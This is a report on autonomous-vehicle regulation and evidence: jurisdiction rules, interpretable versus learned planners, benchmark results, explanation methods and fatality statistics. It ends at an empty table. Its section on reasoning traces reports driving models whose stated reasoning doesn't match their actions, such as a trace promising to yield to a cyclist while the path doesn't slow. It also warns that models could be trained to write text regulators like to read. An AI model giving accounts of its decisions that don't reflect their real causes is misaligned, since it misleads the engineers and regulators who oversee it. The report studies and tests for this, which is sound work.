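California requires approval before launch, which federal law does not. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and another to offer the cars to the public. A company that carries passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. For a deployment permit, the company must describe where the car can drive itself, certify that it can't do so anywhere else, and summarize its testing. A revision the DMV proposed in 2025 would also require a safety case.

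State law also requires the car to save at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before any collision, in a form that nobody can alter, and the company must keep the data for three years. This is a much more useful record of the van scene than the EU's list of events. Investigators could look for the frame in which the pedestrian's foot first appeared, and engineers could run the recording through the network again. However, sensor data show only what the car could have seen, so they don't reveal what its software recognised or why it failed to brake.

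Companies testing self-driving cars must report collisions to the DMV within ten days. Since July 2026, police have also been able to give a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send that notice to the DMV. The state can suspend or revoke a permit, which gives companies a strong reason to answer its questions.

### The rules side by side

South Korea's duty comes closest to requiring an explanation by law, because it covers the AI's results and the criteria behind them. The EU's clause on input variables comes closest among rules written for vehicles. A government wanting to go further could combine the two by requiring the developer to explain a recorded decision and then show, by changing the inputs, that the explanation is true.

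| Jurisdiction | Must the model be explainable? | What must the maker show? | What must it log or report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | No, but the maker must describe how each input affects the car's behaviour | Test results, a safety argument and a sound safety management system, all before approval | 17 kinds of event in the car; serious events without delay; a yearly report |
| South Korea | No, but the company must explain results and main criteria as far as technically feasible | For high-impact AI, plans for managing risk, explaining results and human oversight | Documents on AI safety measures; automated driving data from the car |
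| Britain | Not under the 2024 Act; the safety principles aren't yet in force | That the car drives safely and legally, judged against those principles | Data that the authorisation rules specify; answers to officials' demands |
| China | No such duty in published accounts of the 2026 standard | A safety case, safety assurance throughout the product's life, and conformity tests | Data from a recorder, under a separate standard |
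| US, federal | No | Self-certification to standards that don't test how an ADS drives | Serious crashes within five days; lesser ones monthly |
| California | No | A test summary and limits on where the car drives; a safety case under the revision proposed in 2025 | Sensor data from 30 seconds before a collision; collisions during testing within ten days |

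## Does an interpretable design make a car drive worse?

Before requiring interpretable models, a government would want to know whether they make a car drive worse, and by how much. Rudin expects little or no loss of accuracy, whereas in the invented example earlier we assumed that an interpretable car would injure 10% more people. So far the evidence mostly supports Rudin on the planner, the part of the system that picks the car's path. The evidence doesn't cover interpretable perception, because none of the systems compared here turns camera images into objects in a way that people can follow.

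### A planner that has to go through named concepts

A concept-based model is the most direct attempt to make a neural network readable without replacing it. Engineers first write a list of concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The model then works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the sensor data x into a long list of numbers, h = f(x), which nobody can read.
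2. A classifier turns those numbers into a probability for each concept, c = q(h).
3. The last stage picks a path from the probabilities alone, y = g(c).

For the pedestrian by the van, the model might give "close to pedestrian" a probability of 0.92 and "approaching stopped vehicle" 0.10, and the car would brake. An engineer could change 0.92 to 0.02 and see whether the car still brakes. The drawback is that the car's path can depend only on the listed concepts. If none of them covers a van that might be hiding someone, the model has no proper way to slow down for one.

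*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this kind called CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). It comes from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers put the concept classifier in the middle of an existing planner and trained the modified planner to imitate the original's decisions. The training data contained 130 million labelled examples.

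*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that driving performance on a benchmark changed by less than 1%. That is encouraging, but CW-Net was copying an early experimental planner that Tomov acknowledges had "notable gaps". A better planner might be harder to match because it probably uses more detail than a short list of concepts can hold.

According to MIT News, the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But even when a concept model identifies concepts accurately, information that the concepts don't name can reach its last stage, a problem called information leakage. The difference between a probability of 0.31 and one of 0.35, for instance, could encode something about the curve of the road. De Santis, who worked on a different concept-based method, told MIT News that such a model "might secretly use concepts we are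 unaware of". If CW-Net does this, part of its good score comes from information that people can't read.

### What the safety drivers learned from CW-Net

Motional also tested CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver. MIT News reports that the tests took place on a private track, while Tomov, who helped lead the research, says they included public roads around Las Vegas. Both describe individual episodes, but neither reports the number of drives.

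In one episode, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

In another case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display showed that the planner's own path would have led to a collision and that a separate emergency system was doing the braking. The driver then became more careful around the cyclist, although the car's successful stops alone would have given no reason to.

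These episodes are good evidence that concepts can expose a bad planner, but they don't show how well a concept-based car drives. Motional's cars also had an emergency brake and software that turned an experimental planner's rough path into a safe one the car could follow. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes this software. With both protections, even a car with a poor planner could have an uneventful drive. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) adds that nobody has yet shown that the warnings come early enough for a driver to act on them reliably.

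### How simple rules beat learned planners in 2023

Benchmarks allow larger comparisons. nuPlan, one of the most widely used, rebuilds real drives in simulation and lets a planner take over the car. It gives the planner the true positions of other road users and a detailed map, so it tests planning without perception. It scores each scene from 0 to 100. A serious failure, such as a collision that is the car's fault, reduces the score to zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of factors such as progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision.

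In 2023, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced a planner made of hand-written rules, PDM-Closed. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, explain how it works:

1. It searches the map for the lane centreline to follow.
2. It draws up 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds and three positions (on the centreline, or a metre to either side).
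3. It forecasts that everyone else will keep moving at their current speed and in their current direction.
4. It simulates each candidate, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
5. It brakes hard if it expects a collision within two seconds.

PDM-Closed scores 15 candidate paths, and an engineer can print the scores to see why one was chosen. In the study, the planner itself scored 92 to 93. An even simpler rule for following the car ahead scored 76 to 77, which still beat the best learned planner in the study. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned part added won that year's nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

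The result challenged the assumption that machine learning had made rules obsolete, but PDM-Closed had an advantage because it picks its path with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own score. It also did badly on rare scenes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) added hazards such as crashed cars and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, and PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, though no other planner tested did better.

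PDM-Closed's score fell because it couldn't change lanes and chose its route line only once, at the start. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule-based planner called RAD that can change lanes and updates its route at every step. RAD scored 72 on the same set of rare scenes, known as interPlan. But it needed more components, including a library of paths taken from human driving and a rule for when to relax other rules. People can still follow RAD's choices, though with more effort than PDM-Closed's.

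### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary nuPlan scenes. Le Large and colleagues list a score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation. Their own hybrid, Mosaic, scores highest. It runs PDM-Closed alongside a learned planner, rejects any path it predicts will cause a collision, and picks the better of the remaining paths.

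NAVSIM, another benchmark, uses real camera images and checks a short planned path while the other traffic follows its recorded movements. *MORE* (2026) gives the formula for its original score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable surface, EP how much progress it makes, TTC the time left before a possible collision, and C comfort. According to *EponaX* (2026), human drivers score 94.8 overall. They score 100 on both NC and DAC and lose nearly all their points on progress, where they score 87.5.

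*DriveZero* (2026) reports the first end-to-end model to beat the human score. The model scored above 99 on those two safety measures and 92.5 on progress. So it beat the humans by getting further along the road, which is little evidence that it is safer.

Bench2Drive tests a car on 220 routes in twelve simulated towns. The routes average about 150 metres, or roughly 33 kilometres in total. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions, so a car that finishes a route with a factor of 0.6 scores 60. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95 for TFv6, an end-to-end model.

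The planners in the table's first three score columns receive true data about the scene, while the end-to-end models work from sensors. The nuPlan and interPlan figures are for simulated traffic that reacts to the car. Scores in different rows aren't comparable. The figure for the learned planner PLUTO comes from *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026).

| Benchmark | Rules only | Rules plus learning | Learned planner | End-to-end model |
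| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuPlan, ordinary scenes | 92.1 (PDM-Closed) | 94.2 (Mosaic) | 93.8 (GIGAFLOW) | – |
| nuPlan, hard scenes | 80.5 (RAD) | 82.0 (Diffusion Planner with rules) | 70.8 (LAD) | – |
| interPlan, rare scenes | 72 (RAD) | 74 (RAD-LAD) | 40 (LAD) | – |
| NAVSIM | 89.1 (PDM-Closed) | – | 95.8 (DriveRL) | above 94.8 (DriveZero-Scale) |
| Bench2Drive | – | – | 64.7 (PLUTO) | 95 (TFv6) |

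On the nuPlan benchmark, rule-based planners do slightly worse than learned ones in ordinary scenes and much better in hard ones. Results for road works are similar. In *Dash2Sim* (2026), a rule-based planner beat every purely learned one by 20 to 35 points when the other traffic didn't react, and a hybrid of the two approaches did best. But on the NAVSIM benchmark, learned planners clearly outperform the rule-based PDM-Closed, even when they have to rely on cameras and PDM-Closed is given the true scene.

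TFv6 learned by imitating a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's true data. Nguyen and colleagues note that the performance of earlier models trained this way had levelled off well below that of the drivers they imitated. Readable rules could evidently drive those routes very well if they were given accurate data on where everything was.

Hybrids do best in all three rows where they appear, which matters for the milder kind of mandate, one that requires a layer of rules to check each path. Mosaic's collision check is easy to read, and it made the driving safer. Over 1,118 scenes, Mosaic had 40 at-fault collisions without the check and 16 with it. Most of the 16 were due to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that began with a crash already unavoidable. But the check doesn't make the whole planner readable. Mosaic used the learned planner's path in about 71% of time steps,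 and the check doesn't show why the learned planner proposed that path.

Adding language seems to slow a planner down more than it worsens the driving. LAD, the learned planner from Ghosh and colleagues, can write a few words of reasoning before it picks a path. Training it on text raised its score on hard scenes from 68.9 to 70.8. But it takes 43 milliseconds to plan without writing anything and 102 milliseconds when it writes up to ten tokens (words or parts of words). At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 0.8 metres in the extra 59 milliseconds.

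### Changing the planner and nothing else

Most of these scores compare whole systems that differ in many ways. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) comes closer to isolating the planner's effect. Look took UniAD, an end-to-end research model, left its perception unchanged, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. Look tested each version in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from real drives and adds other cars.

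UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the textbook planners did better and seven did worse, though only six of the gains and two of the losses were clearly larger than chance. The best planner, which scored 41.8, searches for a drivable path around obstacles and then adjusts the path and speed to minimise a written penalty. In the 80 scenes with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it 31 times and the textbook planner 13 times. When another car steered straight at the self-driving car, the textbook planner had no advantage, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't predict the swerve.

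Picking the best of sixteen after seeing the results slightly inflates the winner's score, but the runner-up scored 41.0, so luck is an unlikely explanation. UniAD's age is a bigger problem, since it dates from 2023 and a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenes. HUGSIM also adds only cars, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when pedestrians step out from behind vans, and its score doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

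Even so, this is the most useful result for a regulator. The textbook planner receives only objects, forecasts and road outlines that people can also read, plus the car's own motion and route instructions. It has no direct access to the camera images, so it should pass the test of deleting a pedestrian from the intermediate data to see whether the car still brakes. On this evidence, a developer could meet that requirement with a planner that drives better than one fairly old learned planner, though not as well as the best new ones.

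### Readable perception is harder

A readable planner depends on something else to find pedestrians. PDM-Closed gets their positions from the benchmark, and Look's planners get them from UniAD's neural networks. A real car has to work them out from pixels. The prototype networks that Rudin helped develop show that partly readable image recognition is possible for birds and car models, but none of the planners in the table used that kind of recognition to drive.

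A more modest option is to keep ordinary neural networks for perception and give the planner only their readable outputs. Elluswamy's objection was that boxes leave out useful details. *Bench2Drive-Plan* reports a relevant experiment, in which five planners that already received true data about the scene were also given the front camera image. If boxes leave out a lot, the image should help.

On Bench2Drive, which is simulated, four of the five planners got slightly worse. On NAVSIM, which has real photographs, three improved and two got slightly worse. PLUTO's score rose from 87.9 to 89.5, and the largest gain was 6.9 points, for a planner that started at only 64.1. The NAVSIM result deserves more weight because simulated streets probably contain few details that the labels miss. It suggests that Elluswamy has a point but that the loss is often small. The test used a simple method of adding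 the images, and a better one might extract more useful information from them.

Better perception also doesn't guarantee better driving. The same researchers took VAD, the model that Li and colleagues had fed blank images, and replaced its camera-based perception with true data. Its score rose only from 44.3 to 48.8. Changing how VAD represented and learned its path, while keeping the cameras, raised the score to 56.4. Engineering choices unrelated to readability can therefore affect driving more than the differences people argue about.

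### What cars on real roads can show

Waymo's record shows that a company can run a large driverless service with readable intermediate outputs and an onboard layer that checks each path, but it can't show whether the cars would drive better or worse without these features. Waymo's cars also aren't interpretable in Rudin's sense, because they rely heavily on neural networks.

Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't settle the question either. Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, the companies operate in different places, and most Teslas running FSD have a human ready to brake. A difference in crash rates could come from any of these. Comparing Teslas before and after the company replaced its hand-written rules in 2024 looks more promising, because the same cars ran both kinds of software. But a person was supervising both, and Tesla could have changed its training data and much else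 at the same time.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would put a readable planner and a learned one in the same car, with the same sensors, map, perception software and emergency brake. Heim and colleagues showed this is feasible by running both a learned planner and a classical one on Motional's cars in Las Vegas through the same software wrapper. The two planners would also need similar amounts of data, computing power and tuning time. PLUTO scored 64.7 on Bench2Drive after training on the official dataset, while TFv6 reached 95 with a larger dataset made specially for it, so the gap is weak evidence about which design is better.

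The hard scenes in nuPlan are ones where PDM-Closed performed poorly, so testing on them puts it at a disadvantage and favours a planner like RAD that fixes PDM-Closed's particular faults. An outsider should choose the scenes, include plenty of pedestrians and cyclists, and use a score that neither planner's design copies.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's separate comfort measure mostly rewarded cars for standing still. Its correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97. A fair comparison should therefore report speed and collisions separately, so that a planner can't look safe just by not moving.

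It would also have to be much bigger than these benchmarks. Suppose the learned planner hits the pedestrian in 2.0% of van scenes and the readable one in 2.2%, which is the 10% difference assumed earlier. The number of scenes each planner needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average collision rate and d is the difference between the two rates. That comes to about 82,000 scenes each, or fewer if both planners face identical ones. nuPlan's standard test has 1,118.

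## Do explanations show the real cause of a decision?

South Korea's law lets a developer use an uninterpretable network and explain its decisions afterwards. That is a reasonable compromise if the explanations are true. A false explanation could be worse than none, because it could lead engineers to repair the wrong part or a court to blame the wrong cause.

### Five explanations of one stop

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van just as the brake lights of the car in front come on. The self-driving car slows by 6 metres per second every second. It would have slowed by 4 for the pedestrian alone, by 3 for the brake lights alone, and not at all with neither in view. These numbers are invented.

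Engineers often make heat maps with Grad-CAM, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the features it has found in each region of the image. Here the map might show a bright patch over the pedestrian and a fainter one over the brake lights. A bright patch at the van's edge could mean that the network responded to a foot or to the van itself.

SHAP ranks inputs by how much each contributed. It adds them one at a time and averages over every possible order. The contribution of input i is

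φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(earlier inputs and i) − f(earlier inputs)],

where f is the braking the network would choose. The pedestrian contributes 4 if added first and 6 − 3 = 3 if added second, which averages 3.5. The brake lights get 2.5. The list can't show how the two relate. The car in front may have been braking for the same pedestrian.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the car not to brake. Here, both the pedestrian and the brake lights would have had to be absent, because the car would still have braked for the brake lights if only the pedestrian were removed. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) treat this problem formally in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* by removing obstacles from a simulated crash. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash,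 but removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough.

If the car still brakes after an assessor erases a pedestrian from the scene, the assessor should also erase the brake lights ahead before concluding that the network ignored the pedestrian.

A causal graph shows causes and effects as boxes joined by arrows. One arrow would run from the pedestrian to our car's braking, and two more would run from the pedestrian to the car in front and from that car to ours. Engineers can draw the arrows themselves or have an algorithm infer them from data. If each arrow has an equation, they can calculate E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome Y if somebody set X to x. That can differ from the average in recordings where X happened to be x. For example, the recorded car might brake less at night only because it meets fewer people then.

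The last kind, a reasoning trace, is the easiest to read. The model writes it before planning the path, but the path doesn't have to come from the trace. The last stage of a concept-based planner such as CW-Net uses only the concepts. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, however, the part that generates the path uses the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the trace, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). The model could therefore brake partly because of the brake lights even if they don't appear in the trace.

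### What the safety standards require

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, treats explainability as a safety-related property. It describes an AI failure as a chain in which some condition triggers a weakness, the weakness produces an error, and the error spreads through the system. Its safety analysis has to identify those weaknesses and errors. In the van's case, the network might have trained on few backlit pedestrians, so in low sun it missed this one and the van braked late. The specification lists counterfactual analysis and one type of causal graph among the techniques, but it doesn't prescribe a method for finding such a chain.

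*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines which explanation methods could supply what the standards require. All four authors work for NVIDIA. They derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, two other ISO standards on vehicle safety and University of York guidance on machine learning. One criterion is that the output contain "a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour". They scored six methods on whether their type of output could meet each criterion, with 2 points for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. SHAP gets 0 on the causal path because it produces a ranked list, which doesn't show what causes what, however accurate it is.

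| Method | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed | Points out of 38 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graph with equations | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing (following an effect back to its source) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

The study divides a driving system's life into seven stages. At each one, it compares the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four:

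gap = (best causal score − best other score) ÷ maximum score.

Methods for identifying hazards are scored on four criteria, for a maximum of 8 points: a directed chain, a measured effect, control for confounding (a hidden common cause) and a list of triggering conditions. The causal graph scored 8 and counterfactuals, the next best method, scored 3, a gap of (8 − 3) ÷ 8 = 62.5%. The gap was 50% for both incident investigation and data management, while causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages. The authors conclude that a causal method is necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%.

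That conclusion depends heavily on how they read the standards. They took "causal" evidence to mean evidence that predicts the effect of an intervention, and they acknowledge that other readings would treat the methods more equally. Requiring arrows favours a method that draws them. They also scored the methods themselves and have not yet used the outside raters they propose. Their employer, NVIDIA, promotes reasoning traces, but these came fourth, so its interests don't seem to have decided the ranking.

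Current practice looks poor by this measure. Priyadershi and colleagues consulted two surveys of driving research, in which SHAP, heat maps and similar methods dominate and causal graphs don't appear at any stage.

### The right format with the wrong contents

The NVIDIA team also tried three of the methods on 1,996 clips of real driving, using one NVIDIA model that writes reasoning traces. They altered the camera images in seven ways (brightness, darkness, noise, fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors), each at several strengths. Because they had added each disturbance themselves, they knew the true cause whenever the planned path changed.

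The hardest cases were silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre while the trace stayed the same. SHAP put the true disturbance among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the silent failures the team could match. But SHAP was ranking the inputs of a statistical model that accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how far paths moved, so even a perfect ranking might reveal little about the driving network. This is a severe case of Rudin's complaint about imitations.

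The causal graph scored best, but it linked only three of the seven disturbances to the path: brightness, darkness and noise. A looser statistical threshold added fog. The graph never linked rain, motion blur or blocked sensors to the path, although a comparison of clean and altered clips found effects from all seven disturbances. The paper attributes the missing links to its statistical test, so a better test might find them.

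They also trained a program to work out the disturbance from its later effects. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common answer (30.8%).

In one clip, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal. When the team changed the brightness of the clip, the car's planned path shifted a long way. SHAP ranked brightness eighth in importance, the causal graph identified a symptom further along the chain as the cause, and the trace didn't change.

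An explanation can therefore have the right type of output and still be wrong. A causal graph of the stop beside the van might contain an arrow from the brake lights but none from the pedestrian, perhaps because the data included few people stepping out. The graph would meet the criterion for a directed path but still mislead readers. The paper treats the right type of output as necessary but not sufficient. On the paper's evidence, an investigator who can rerun the scene with one thing changed should trust that experiment over an inferred graph.

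### Whether the path depends on the reasoning trace

Experimenters can change reasoning traces as well as scenes, so traces are easier to check than they look. The most direct test is to remove them. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) used about 50,000 scenes to train some driving models with traces and others without. Over three seconds of driving, the model with traces scored 92.56 out of 100, and the one without them scored 92.58. A model with neither traces nor camera images scored 92.92. The score fell to 54.56 when the researchers kept the traces and images but withheld the written data on the car's motion, history and route.

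They also replaced the decision in the trace with one that contradicted it, and the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. The text evidently had almost no effect in these models. However, a model can pass this test without cameras, so the test is poorly suited to showing the benefits of reasoning, and the result may not hold for harder driving.

Traces do seem to help Alpamayo R1. *Lost in Fog*, by Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA (2026), found that suppressing the model's traces raised the average error in its planned path from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, with lane changes affected most. But the study suppressed the traces by limiting the model to a single token, which also reduced the computation it did before planning. The benefit could come from the extra computation rather than from what the words mean.

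To test the meaning, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the traces of four models and left the images alone. Any change in wording can nudge a model, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording:

effect of an edit = path shift after the edit − path shift after a paraphrase.

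For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives average shifts in metres. ORION's scenes came from a different dataset.

| Model | Delete the trace | Change the stated decision | Blank the cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

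ORION and AutoVLA reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more to a change in meaning. Deleting Alpamayo's reasoning trace moved its planned path hardly more than rewording the trace did, but changing the decision stated in the trace had about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. So the text can change the path, but the model plans much the same path without it.

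Researchers at Uber found a much stronger influence. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty simulated road and repeatedly inserted text about braking for a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual. On another route, the model got stuck in all four attempts, and its traces mentioned imaginary speed bumps and animals. When the researchers inserted text about accelerating, it finished the route all four times.

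These results are compatible with the smaller effects in the table. Alpamayo trained on real images, so it probably saw less well in the simulator, and the Uber team treats its figures as upper bounds. On an empty road, the cameras also provide little information that could counter the text. The older Alpamayo R1 responded only a third to a fifth as strongly. The team attributes the difference to the extra training NVIDIA gave version 1.5 to make its text and actions agree, but version 1.5 also had a stronger base model and more data.

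Shuffling the words of a braking trace did not change its effect on ORION, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the planned path nearly twice as much as the original trace did. Yet ORION's text and driving agreed more often than Alpamayo's, so a test that only compared text with driving would have rated ORION higher.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result for Alpamayo 1.5, whose path did not change when they inserted contradictory traces. They tried this on only one scene, so it carries less weight than the larger tests. They also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between path error and the ability to answer questions about causes in a scene, so a model's good answers about causes are little evidence that it drives well.

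In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked traces from Alpamayo 1.5 against the planned path without altering anything. They judged a third of the 150 traces unreliable, mostly because the traces described the scene wrongly. One cited a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 didn't match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to everyday driving.

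Manalu and colleagues report a worse mismatch. When Alpamayo 1.5's trace described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss. Judging by the path's endpoint probably exaggerates the mismatch because, as Yu and colleagues point out, an ordinary bend can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. For example, a car that edges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. But AutoVLA's path matched its trace in 66 of 74 scenes by the same measure, so bends may not explain all of the mismatch.

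### Would a law reward plausible text?

These results support an objection to any legal duty to explain. If officials judge explanations by reading them, developers will train models to write what officials like to read, because that is much easier than changing how the network picks a path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) shows why even a careful reader could miss the problem. A trace that determines the path will be consistent with it, but a model can also write a perfectly consistent trace while computing the path some other way.

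The reply is that officials don't have to rely on reading, because faithfulness can be tested. For the stop beside the van, a test could go like this:

1. Put the model's own trace back in, unchanged. The path should stay the same. In the Uber study it did, in all 24 checks, which showed that the procedure itself wasn't moving the car.
2. Reword the trace without changing its meaning, and measure how far the path moves.
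3. Change the meaning to "The road is clear; keep your speed." Write down beforehand what the path should do if the text controls it, and count how often that happens.
4. Restore the original conditions and erase the pedestrian from the video. Let the model write a new trace, and check both the trace and the path.
5. Erase the brake lights. If the path changes and the trace never mentioned them, the trace left out a real cause.

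The prediction in the third step matters because a model can react to an edit in ways unrelated to the edit's meaning, as ORION did. Research on language models outside driving takes the same precaution. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts only changes to a target answer fixed in advance, and *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a rule determines the correct effect of every edit. In a car, this kind of test is easy for "stop" and "keep going" but not for "proceed carefully".

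Suppose the false text moves the path by 2.4 metres, the rewording by 0.4 and blank cameras by 4.0. Subtracting the effect of the rewording leaves 2.0 metres due to the text's meaning, which is half the effect of blanking the cameras. If the effect of the meaning were close to zero, the trace would be weak evidence about the decision, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues for reasoning models in general. It adds that a faithful trace can still be wrong. If the model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes, the trace "brake for the pedestrian" correctly gives the reason for braking, even though there is no pedestrian.

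Manalu and colleagues erased more than 400 objects that appeared as reasons in three models' reasoning traces. The erased objects consistently disappeared from the new traces, which is encouraging, but the models' new paths didn't always match the new traces.

A high faithfulness score isn't always desirable. Given the false text "the road is clear," a safe car should still brake when it sees a pedestrian. A car that followed the text would be faithful to its trace but would hit the pedestrian. A law therefore shouldn't set a minimum influence for the trace. A better rule would require developers who offer traces as evidence to report the test results, so that officials know how much weight to give the text.

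Developers can also train models to give faithful explanations. Foutter and colleagues built a second model that checks whether the trace fits the scene and the path fits the trace, and they rewarded a driving model for passing. On German roads, 61.4% of its outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded mainly for an accurate path. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

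The gains were small in hazardous scenes, where they mattered most. The researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, and their model both recognised the hazard and responded to it in only 7.6% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6%. In one scene, it wrote in its trace that it would yield to a cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down. Another AI model, Google's Gemini, judged whether the explanations and actions were consistent in these comparisons, but an explanation can be consistent with an action without being faithful to the real cause of the decision.

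An unfaithful trace may still be useful as an alarm. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj added mild noise to the images, a change in the trace caught 78.7% of the large path shifts and raised a false alarm in 4.1% of the other cases. Under heavy noise, the figures were 63.3% and 27.1%. Their method compares each noisy image with a clean copy, which a car on the road wouldn't have. Yu and colleagues' check for mismatches between the trace and the path doesn't need one, but it raised many false alarms and missed some unsafe paths that matched their traces.

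All of these tests require someone to run the model with altered text or images, so a written explanation submitted to a regulator isn't enough. The researchers used open models or ones they had trained themselves, and none tested the systems in Waymo's or Tesla's cars. An assessor would also have to test the version that runs in the car. Alpamayo R1 needed 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre chip, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 100 metres in 8 seconds, so a model that fits in a car would have to be much faster.

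## Can safety be proved from results alone?

A regulator who can't yet trust a car's explanations can still count its crashes. That works well for common crashes, but deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet must drive for years before the regulator can conclude much about its death rate.

### How many miles a death rate takes

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without killing anyone. If its true rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of that happening is

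(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

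As human drivers get safer, self-driving cars must drive more miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 272 million miles without a death. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99, which raises the requirement to about 303 million miles.

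A fleet that is safer than human drivers can still fail this test. If it kills half as often as they do, it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If two people die, the 95% upper limit on the fleet's death rate after n miles rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, and the fleet needs about 570 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Testing safety on more common types of crash takes far fewer miles. Waymo publishes the first three human crash rates in this table for the areas where it operates. The fourth comes from the counts in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund.

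| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
| --- | --- | --- |
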